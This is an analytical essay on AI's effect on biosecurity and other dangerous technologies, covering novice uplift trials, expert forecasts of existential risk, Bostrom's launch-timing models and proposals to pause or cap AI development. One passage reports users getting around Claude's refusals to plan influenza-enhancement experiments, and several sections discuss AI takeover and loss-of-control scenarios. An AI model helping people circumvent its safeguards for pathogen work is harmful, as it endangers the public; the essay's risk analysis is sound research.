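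An even more pessimistic assumption is that experiments take up 30% of research time and can't be sped up at all. Infinitely fast thinking would then make research only about 3.3 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.3).

| What a ten-millionfold increase in thinking can do | Progress in ten years, measured in years at the normal pace |
|---|---|
| Replace everything else in research | more than 300 |
| Make up for a fixed number of laboratories | about 170 |
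| Help less and less as experiments become the limit | about 70 |
| Speed up everything except experiments, which take 30% of the time | at most 33 |

Only the first figure is MacAskill and Moorhouse's own; the rest are calculated from their inputs. The 70-year figure is generous because it doesn't account for discoveries getting harder to make. Even 33 years of progress in ten would be a huge change, but the range is so wide that "a century in a decade" is better read as one possibility than a forecast.

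MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and design the rest much better. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) offers some support for this. It describes a test in which language models chose which genes to study next. Every model did worse when the researchers hid the results of its earlier choices, so the models were learning from experiments. A system trained for that purpose did better still. Choosing experiments this way makes each one more useful, but nobody has shown that it makes them thousands of times more useful.

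Their other reply is that a century of progress is an average across all fields. Mathematics and computer science could advance rapidly while medicine made no progress, and the average might still come to a century. This may make the figure defensible, but it also makes it much less useful for comparing technologies, because new mathematics wouldn't by itself lengthen anyone's life or build a molecular factory.

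### Novices in the laboratory

Biology offers the best test, because researchers have measured how much AI helps people with hands-on work as well as work on a screen. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned about half to use the internet and leading AI models without safety filters, and the rest to use the internet with AI blocked. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without instruction on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

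Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The results show no sign of a benefit from AI, but they don't rule one out. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A Bayesian model later pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have cut people's chance of success by about a quarter, or it might have more than doubled it. AI did seem to help people get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish.

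The trial was easier than a real project in some ways. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and participants did separate tasks instead of carrying out one project from start to finish. But the models are now more than a year old, and participants had only four hours of training in using them.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and AI conversations to find out what had gone wrong. In one task, the original figures implied that 56 people with AI had planned the work correctly but only 12 (21%) had carried it out. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan, so the success rate for the manual work could be as high as 41%. The AI had often given bad advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues say the models of 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

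The 41% may be too high for novices in general, since people who planned well may also have been better at the manual work. Still, the new analysis makes it risky to conclude that a lack of manual skill will keep novices out. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn biosecurity professionals against relying on that barrier, arguing that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Their long laboratory experience makes this view worth taking seriously, but it is weaker evidence than a trial.

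AI helps much more with work done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate at computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests that combine biology with programming, leading AI agents matched or beat human experts. One model also wrote and ran a procedure that worked on a laboratory robot.

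Robots could let AI systems that are skilled at on-screen tasks do laboratory work too. NTI's *Risky Business* says that automated laboratories, which people can use remotely, are removing the need for years of hands-on training, and that research without any human involvement may be possible within a decade. A robot completing one procedure successfully is still far short of doing research on its own. NTI also lists a shortage of data among the limits on AI in biology, and much of that data must come from slow physical experiments.

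### What forecasters and developers expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

| Situation | Median expert's estimate for the year |
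|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards would stop people from downloading the leading models or tricking them into giving dangerous help, and would require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Together they would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). They span AI policy and biosecurity, so the survey gives no reason to drop work on either. Progress on them is uneven. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* lists a *Science* article on new American rules for ordering synthetic DNA, but anyone can still download capable AI models and run them privately.

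Most of the experts didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, later asked 77 forecasters and experts about the novice trial and the risk of an outbreak in 2028. The median estimate of the risk was still 0.3%, not the 1.5% that the earlier answers implied. The comparison is loose, because the groups were different and the later question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. But it suggests that answers to "what if" questions overstate how much a written test would change people's minds.

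The median forecaster in this group had expected 27% of the novices with AI to succeed. When the forecasters learned that only 5.2% had, their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell to 0.2%. But their original risk estimates varied widely, with the middle half running from 0.005% to 1%.

AI companies also judge how dangerous their own models are. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help that would let a well-resourced team create new ones without the rare expertise normally needed. Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and it treats the later Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model too.

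In *Claude Fable 5*, a safety report from June 2026, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 hadn't reached CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that the model without safeguards could give significant help to well-resourced attackers. By September, Anthropic was releasing its newest model in two forms. The company's *System Card* (2026) says the version for general use has extra biology safeguards, and it again finds that the model is below CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, points out that this finding depends heavily on labor-intensive tests that outsiders would find hard to repeat.

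Hacking is a useful comparison with laboratory biology because it is done entirely on computers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says GPT-6 Astra has reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The published evidence doesn't show AI being this capable in laboratory biology, which is what one would expect if physical work is the main thing slowing AI down.

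### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

The bottlenecks slow vaccine developers more than weapon makers, because a new vaccine needs human trials and official approval, which a weapon doesn't. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that American regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the rules required 15 days' public notice. Using AI to design the vaccine faster wouldn't have shortened that delay.

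Experts in Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发 专家：知识门槛正在降低*, an article on AI and bioweapons, say that developing a bioweapon also takes professional skill and tens of thousands of dollars' worth of equipment and materials. A government could easily meet these requirements, but they are a serious obstacle for a lone amateur.

The clearest documented cases on the attacking side involve trained scientists. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that in five cases researchers had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. According to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, one group planned experiments that might have made a dangerous influenza virus spread more easily. After Claude refused to help, some users found ways around its restrictions. Anthropic closed the accounts.

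Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so these cases don't prove that anybody wanted a weapon. But they fit the view of Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, that AI amplifies expertise people already have. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant experience, so their trial didn't measure how much AI helps experts. If Sandberg and Nelson are right that strong actors are usually the greater danger, the best evidence so far is about people who usually pose less danger.

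Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that 16 of the designs infected and killed *E. coli*. On the defensive side, such viruses might one day treat infections, but the work also shows that AI can help create a working virus.

Britain has since set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab aims to speed up medical research and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

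AI will probably help attackers sooner than it helps defenders whose products have to go through trials. Detection is more promising, since software that recognises an unfamiliar pathogen doesn't need safety trials in people. Respirators and air filters gain least from AI, because they are held back by a shortage of factories and orders rather than ideas. But they also work without AI, which is a good reason to buy them now.

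### What AI needs from other fields

AI also depends on chips, electricity and people. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that robots will eventually build factories, power stations and more robots, perhaps doubling industrial output every few years or even every few months. They accept that this growth would start gradually, because people would have to help build the first advanced robots. Until robots can do this work, a shortage of power or chips could slow AI and the technologies it is expected to speed up.

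Other technologies could affect AI too. Atomically precise manufacturing, if it worked, could make better chips. A severe pandemic would keep power-station workers and chip makers at home, so respirators for essential workers would protect AI companies along with everyone else. But AI can keep advancing without molecular factories or genetically enhanced researchers, while many of the hoped-for advances in those technologies now depend on AI.

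AI would help some of these technologies more than others. Surveillance depends most directly on AI, because software has to interpret what the cameras record. Nanotechnology might benefit greatly, since AI already helps to design proteins, though people would still have to build and test the machines. Human enhancement would probably speed up least. Even if AI could suggest a drug against ageing tomorrow, a trial that measured its effect on human lifespan would take decades, and genetically selected children would still take years to grow up.

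### If AI stopped advancing today

If AI never improved again but people kept the models they already have, most of the biological danger would remain. Laboratories would still have accidents, governments could still run secret weapons programmes, and scientists could still work towards mirror bacteria. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to count accidental outbreaks as well as deliberate ones. If the yearly risk stayed at 0.2–0.3%, the chance of at least one such outbreak in 30 years would be about 6–9%. The forecasters' estimates allowed for some further progress in AI, so the risk without it might be a little lower.

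If AI stopped advancing, much of the danger from surveillance would remain. Police could go on using facial recognition, and governments could use existing models to search recordings and messages. But a ruler would still need human soldiers and officials, so a regime that lasted for thousands of years would be much less likely. Progress in molecular nanotechnology would return to its earlier slow pace. The risk that superintelligent machines take control would largely disappear.

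AI is therefore a strong reason to worry more about engineered pathogens, but most of the existing biological risk doesn't come from AI, and working only on AI would leave it in place.

A repeat of the novice trial with current models would be the most useful next step. It would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as before, to have a good chance of detecting a rise in success from 6.6% to 13.2%. Parry and colleagues' forecasters said in advance that if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, their median estimate of the yearly outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. A separate trial with experienced biologists, working on harmless tasks, would help show whether AI mainly makes already capable people more capable.

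The best evidence for the broader claim that AI could deliver a century of progress in a decade would come from fields where experiments are slow. It would have to show that laboratories with AI reach confirmed results with far fewer experiments than similar laboratories without it, or that many more new treatments complete human trials each year. A large increase in the number of AI-designed molecules would be weak evidence, because most of the delay comes after design.

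## Which technology should arrive first?

AI that speeds up dangerous technologies might also protect people from them. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that the order in which technologies arrive therefore matters. A superintelligence that did what people wanted could design vaccines against engineered viruses and find ways to detect or block molecular weapons. Biotechnology and nanotechnology couldn't protect people from AI in the same way. People who survived the arrival of molecular factories would still have to build a safe superintelligence, and the factories might make that harder by supplying much faster chips.

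Bostrom wants superintelligence to arrive before other dangerous technologies, but he also wants people to have had time to learn how to control it, so the order he prefers doesn't imply that it should come soon. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the dangers of other technologies as the strongest argument for hastening superintelligence. It also points out that slowing those technologies down could produce the same order without leaving less time for AI safety work.

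### State risks and step risks

A *state risk* grows with the time spent in a dangerous situation. Asteroid impact is an example, because each year without a defence adds another chance of being hit. A *step risk* occurs once, during a transition. The terms are Bostrom's, though Ord calls a step risk a transition risk (Binder 2021, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*). A state risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 1% over a decade and 9.5% over a century, so moving slowly increases the total risk. Waiting doesn't change a step risk unless people use the time to prepare.

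Superintelligence is mainly a step risk, because so much depends on whether the first superintelligent systems have acceptable aims. AI systems already in use add a state risk, because people could misuse them or lose control of them in any year. The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe is also closer to a state risk.

Engineered pathogens are mostly a state risk, because an accident or an attack could happen at any time. Mirror bacteria are an exception, because the danger begins only if somebody builds them, and people could decline to take that step.

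Molecular nanotechnology would bring both kinds of risk. The first working factory could set off an arms race, and as long as many groups owned factories, any of them might use theirs to make weapons. Surveillance tools create a state risk that a ruler will use them to stay in power forever, although they might also reduce the state risk from pathogens. Human enhancement carries little existential risk of either kind, and matters here mainly because more capable people might make the other risks larger or smaller.

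Dangerous pathogens and surveillance tools already exist, so superintelligence can't arrive before them. Bostrom's argument about the order of arrival applies to technologies people haven't built yet, such as molecular factories, mirror life and worse bioweapons.

### Two examples with invented figures

Suppose superintelligence carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe and molecular nanotechnology carries a 5% risk. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and its chance of survival is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the chance is 90%. Developing nanotechnology first would be as safe only if people learned enough from it to cut the AI risk from 10% to about 5.3%.

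Now suppose the world faces a background risk of 0.1% a year until a safe superintelligence removes it. Launching today gives a 90% chance of survival. Waiting a year gives a chance of 0.999 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the AI risk a year from now. This is above 90% if *p* is below about 9.91%, so a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the AI risk by more than about 0.09 percentage points.

That threshold is low. Even if the background risk were 1% a year, a fall of about 0.91 percentage points would be enough. Bostrom also thinks the state risks of life before superintelligence are low compared with the step risk from AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to this part of the book.

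Both examples assume that a safe superintelligence would remove the other dangers. If it removed only half of the nanotechnology risk, the chance of survival with AI first would fall to about 87.8%. If it removed none, the order would make no difference. If it doubled the nanotechnology risk by helping more people build factories, the chance would fall to 81%, making AI first the worse order. This is a real possibility, because a superintelligence that obeys its owner won't necessarily protect anybody else.

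The first example also assumes that the AI risk is the same whenever AI arrives. If putting AI first meant rushing it, and rushing raised the AI risk above 14.5%, it would be safer for nanotechnology to arrive first.

The two risks are also unlikely to be independent. A world that handled nanotechnology badly would probably handle AI badly too. In the extreme case, every world that failed with nanotechnology would have failed with AI anyway, so survival would be 90% in either order.

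### The cost of waiting to people now alive

The examples cover only humanity's survival, but about 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might save many of them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to launch one to give people now alive the longest expected lives. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400 years by giving everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching at once then gives them longer expected lives than never launching if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, meaning any risk below about 97%.

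People could also launch later, when AI is safer. In Bostrom's simplest model, the yearly death rate is *m₀* = 1/40 before the launch and *m₁* = 1/1,400 after it. The AI risk starts at *p₀*, and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate *r*. The best time to launch is

**t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]**

or immediately, if the formula gives zero or less. In effect, people should keep waiting for as long as the gain in safety outweighs the ordinary deaths. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival could reason in the same way, but would count the background risk of 0.1% a year instead of ordinary deaths. The table applies both versions to invented figures.

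| AI risk now | Share of the risk that research removes each year | Best wait for people now alive | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | none | 10 years |
| 10% | 10% | none | 22 years |
| 10% | 50% | 1.6 years | 6 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | 170 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 8 years |

For people now alive, the longest waits are best when safety research moves at a moderate pace, because very slow research makes waiting pointless and very fast research soon lowers the risk enough to launch. But the difference between the last two columns is more important. With a 10% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best choice under Bostrom's formula is to launch now, while under the survival version it is to wait 22 years, until the risk is below 1%. People who agreed on every probability could therefore still disagree about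 when to launch.

The formula also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. At a constant death rate of 1 in 40, 2.5% of people would die each year. The actual rate is about 0.8% (170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year), because most people aren't yet old. At that lower rate, a 10% risk that fell by a tenth each year would justify waiting perhaps three to five years.

Based on his more detailed models, Bostrom suggests moving quickly until there is an AGI system that can be tested, then pausing, typically for months or a few years, before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety researchers now have to guess what AGI will be like. Once they have a real system to test, he expects them to make very rapid progress for weeks or months, then slower progress.

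The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That is a fair reading of the first half of the slogan. Bostrom says in the forum version that he had also meant to analyse how to minimise existential risk but left this out because of length. The bigger weakness of his plan is that developers would have to stop just when deploying the system had become most valuable to them.

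In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) finds that the acceptable risk also depends on how much people value extra wealth. He imagines AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and admits that the risk figure is made up. If each doubling of income is worth the same to people, then in his model they should use the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for incomes 55 times higher. If the value of extra income falls faster, as economists often assume, they should stop after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%. At a yearly risk of 2%, they shouldn't use the AI at all in either case.

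People would accept more risk for the prospect of a longer life. In an article from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, Jones says that halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4% to 25% or more. He and Bostrom use different models, but in both, the prospect of longer life can justify risks that greater wealth alone often would not.

### Could faster progress be safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological progress could reduce the overall risk of catastrophe. If the danger at any moment depends on the current level of technology, moving faster means spending less time at each dangerous level. Stopping progress forever is the worst choice, because even a small constant risk eventually leads to catastrophe. They add that richer societies are willing to pay more for safety, so the danger may rise at first and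 later fall. In their illustration, which puts today's risk at about 0.1% a year, a sudden ten-year leap in all technology raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65% to 65.7%.

Step risks complicate this. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the yearly danger can also increase with the pace of development raised to a power, *ζ*. Leaving policy aside, doubling the pace halves the time that a given amount of progress takes and multiplies the yearly danger by 2^ζ, so it multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ−1). The total risk falls by 29% if *ζ* is 0.5, stays the same if it is 1, and rises by 41% if it is 1.5. Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't estimate *ζ* for AI, so the model can't show whether faster AI development is safer.

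In a revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive. But the original result applies only when every technology speeds up equally. The 2024 version says that encouraging vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing the pace of all research. The paper is therefore a poor argument for accelerating AI alone. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion, adds that the case for speed probably fails if the peak of danger is high enough, as it might be with AGI.

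### Changing the order on purpose

In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the strategy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. *Differential technological development*, an introduction to the idea, considers the worry that this is futile because people will eventually develop every feasible technology. But this claim, known as the completion conjecture, does not specify the order in which technologies arrive, and a vaccine is much more useful if it arrives before the virus than after it.

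In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned the idea into a principle for funders and governments. They distinguish three kinds of protective technology. *Safety technologies* make a risky technology itself less dangerous, as built-in screening does for DNA-making machines. *Defensive technologies*, such as respirators, protect people from it. *Substitute technologies* provide the same benefit with less danger, as a method of making vaccines without live virus might.

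In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related approach called d/acc, where the "d" stands for both "defensive" and "decentralised". He wants faster progress on protection against disease, cyberattacks and false information, preferably with tools that no central authority controls. The approach should appeal to people who worry about Bostrom's case for mass surveillance, since defences such as air filters give governments no new power over anyone. It helps less when attackers and defenders need the same tool, such as an AI system that finds flaws in software. It may also fail against a superintelligence that could get round any defence people built.

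Markets won't necessarily produce defensive technologies first. In *Preparing for Launch*, Fist, Burga and Hwang argue that AI won't by default neutralise the new risks it creates, and that the United States should actively shape its progress. For biology, that could mean paying for air filters, respirators and detection before AI makes attacks easier. Molecular nanotechnology is advancing so slowly that it needs little restraint.

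### Can anyone slow AI down?

Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban on advanced AI. Others asked for much less in 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that slowing the growth of AI capabilities could buy a year or two for safety research and testing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, listed four options:

- a temporary pause in improving the most capable models
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, such as 70% and 25%
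- a rule that AI companies use older models for their own research, for example models from nine months earlier
- a cap on the existential risk that each company may create, such as 1% a month

The cap is less strict than it may sound. A risk of 1% a month comes to about 11% a year for one company, and to a combined risk of about 30% a year for three companies if their risks are independent.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, tests whether a leading company could obey a cap close to 1% a month without losing its lead. The AI Futures Project thinks the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, therefore allows each advance to arrive up to 12 months late. His scenario relies on the group's judgements and works as follows:

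1. At full speed, the company needs 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. The risk of permanently losing control on the way is 75%.
2. Without new safety knowledge, the danger from the final model would be about 57 times the cap. Safety research would have to halve it nearly six times.
3. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the company devotes all its computing power to safety. The whole task takes about 17 months.
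4. The company has 18 + 12 = 30 months. It can't keep both promises unless safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, and it may need somewhat more, because it also has to develop the AI.

Gan proposes doing the safety research first and then following the original schedule. In this scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, so a company that starts a year late can repeat its original path with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend much of the rest on safety. In one version of this plan, the risk of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

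These figures show what would have to be true for a one-year delay to work. As Gan says, nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. If the research is much less productive than he assumes, a year won't be enough.

The growth in computing power that makes his plan cheap could also make a pause backfire. In the same model, a company that paused for a year and then resumed using half its computing power would do research twice as fast as before. Bostrom warns of a similar jump after a pause. A pause should therefore come with a limit on how fast companies can go afterwards.

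He lists many other ways a pause could go wrong. A pause that came too early might make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes. Strict enforcement could leave behind a control system that makes permanent tyranny easier.

Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading company uses up some of its lead. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, but he says any lead is now only a few months. An international agreement could last longer, though it would need inspections and might become a permanent ban. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise finds that the balance between speed and safety depends on market structure, resources and institutions as well as on technical questions.

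One company could probably delay superintelligence by months, and the leading countries might be able to delay it by a year or two if they cooperated. That could be very valuable if Bostrom is right that safety research will progress rapidly at a late stage. But having genetically enhanced researchers before superintelligence would require a delay of about three decades.

Changing the order of arrival is easier before a technology has customers, as the quick response to the warning about mirror life suggests. AI companies already have large revenues and close rivals, which makes them harder to slow down.

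## What the probability estimates show

The last section used invented risks of 10% and 5%, but researchers have published estimates for some of the same dangers. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the best guesses of people at a conference in Oxford that July. Ord gave his own figures for the following hundred years in *The Precipice*. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and skilled forecasters spent months on similar questions. Aird (2020) collected many other estimates in a database. Two of them, one by Pamlin and Armstrong and one by Ord's critic James Fodor, cover both AI and engineered pathogens.

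The newest figure comes from February 2026, when the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed attendees. The 2028 epidemic forecasts described earlier cover a single year and a much smaller disaster, so they don't belong in this comparison.

| Estimate | Respondents | Outcome and period | AI | Engineered pathogens | Nuclear war | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | conference participants (median) | human extinction before 2100 | 5% | 2% | 1% | 19% |
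| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | two researchers | end of all human life, or a collapse without recovery, within 100 years | 0–10% | 0.0001% | 0.005% | – |
| Ord, 2020 | one philosopher | existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% (1 in 10) | 3.3% (1 in 30) | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | about 17% (1 in 6) |
| Fodor, 2020 | one critic of Ord | within 100 years: existential catastrophe for AI, extinction for pathogens | 0.05% | 0.0002% | – | – |
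| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 88 people for the AI figure (median) | extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 1% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | specialists in each risk, 29 of them for AI (median) | extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | 3% | – | 0.55% | 6% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | 59 people who agreed to publication (median) | extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 | – | – | – | 25% |

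The totals range from 1% to 25%, and even within one group, the median and mean can differ widely. In 2019, users of the forecasting site Metaculus had a median estimate of 1% for human extinction by 2100, but the mean was 8% because a few people gave very high estimates.

Ord reviewed his estimates in *The Precipice Revisited*, about four years after the book came out. He thinks the risk from climate change has fallen and the risk from nuclear war has risen, while the news on pandemics and AI is mixed. His total seems to have changed little. A later podcast page from The Generalist still lists his estimate of the chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe this century as roughly one in six.

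### How the tournament worked

Forecasting tournaments normally reward people for accuracy once the outcomes are known. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that this works poorly for existential risk, because feedback comes very slowly and nearer events that could stand in for the distant ones are hard to find. Someone who made a forecast about 2100 in 2022 would have to wait 78 years for a prize, and no one would be alive to collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction.

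The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were experts, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years, mostly about politics and economics. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, participants worked through four stages, refining their forecasts and written reasons in teams. The organisers gave prizes for good explanations as well as for accuracy.

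For dates after 2030, the organisers used *reciprocal scoring*. Each participant gave a forecast and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others best scored highest. The organisers hoped that people who understand everyone else's reasoning also judge the question well. Some evidence links this skill to accuracy over short periods, but there is none yet for forecasts that run to 2100.

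People with high reciprocal scores gave AI a lower chance of causing extinction by 2100. The top fifth of superforecasters put it at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts, but that top fifth was five people. Superforecasters got their higher scores by predicting one another, and Hadshar notes that they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. I would treat their higher scores as weak evidence about AI.

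The organisers asked about engineered pathogens only in a single survey after the tournament, because the institute's funders worried that a long public argument about how to kill everyone with a virus might spread dangerous information. The superforecasters therefore gave their 0.01% estimate without the months of argument that preceded their AI estimate.

### Why the two groups stayed apart

The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters' median. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

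Different expectations about when powerful AI would arrive explain only part of this gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked people to assume that artificial general intelligence, here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or something equally transformative, had arrived by 2070. Superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of human extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' figure. The most and least worried participants also largely agreed about dozens of nearer-term developments, so they disagreed mainly about what very capable machines would do.

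Superforecasters who doubted the danger said that killing everyone would be extremely hard, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. Those who were worried answered that an AI would have to succeed only once and might improve itself until it found a way, and no experiment in 2022 could have settled the disagreement.

Participants who discussed the announcement online also blamed the format. They wrote comments to mostly anonymous teammates, and one said he often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the details by then. Another suspected that strong team identities made people stubborn. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The published version of the results adds another explanation: people may look for evidence for what they already think, especially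 when nobody will be able to prove them wrong for decades.

In a later project, the institute brought sceptics and worried participants together for a more structured discussion. The two groups' estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI remained roughly 20 percentage points apart. But when they considered the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including large falls in population and very low wellbeing, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Many sceptics evidently think AI could cause great harm, though more slowly or less severely than the worried group expects.

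### How the short-range forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, now that their answers are known. Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters underestimated it more.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
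|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same improvement in language models lay behind all four of these results, so they are not separate tests. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

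Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk, so we can't use it to decide which group to trust about 2100. The superforecasters were wrong about mathematics, but that doesn't mean they are wrong about extinction. Their own answers show that even if they became certain that general AI would arrive by 2070, their estimate would rise only to about 1%, still below the experts' original figure.

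Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom will have said by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave a 9% chance. The outcome will provide more evidence.

### AI compared with pathogens and nuclear war

Dividing one risk estimate by another removes some of the differences in how optimistic respondents are. It also shows which comparisons hold across different groups of respondents.

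| Source and outcome | AI risk ÷ engineered-pathogen risk | AI risk ÷ nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, extinction | 2.5 | 5 |
| Oxford conference, at least 1 billion deaths | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, extinction or permanent collapse | 0 to 100,000 | 0 to 2,000 |
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 3 | 100 |
| Fodor, mixed outcomes | 250 | – |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 38 | 5 |
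| Superforecasters, more than 10% of people die within five years | 2.7 | 0.5 |

Everyone who gives a single figure for the risk of the worst outcomes from AI puts it above the risk from engineered pathogens, by factors ranging from 2.5 to 250. Most of this disagreement is about biology. The highest figure for pathogens is about 33,000 times the lowest, compared with 200 times for the single figures for AI. That fits the dispute over whether any pathogen could kill everyone.

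AI stands out much less for disasters that humanity would survive. The people at Oxford thought an engineered pandemic was twice as likely as AI to kill a billion people. Superforecasters put AI ahead of engineered pandemics, at 2.13%, but their estimate for engineered and natural pandemics together was close behind at 1.8%. They gave nuclear war 4%. Someone who wants to prevent mass death in general would find little reason in these estimates to put AI far above everything else.

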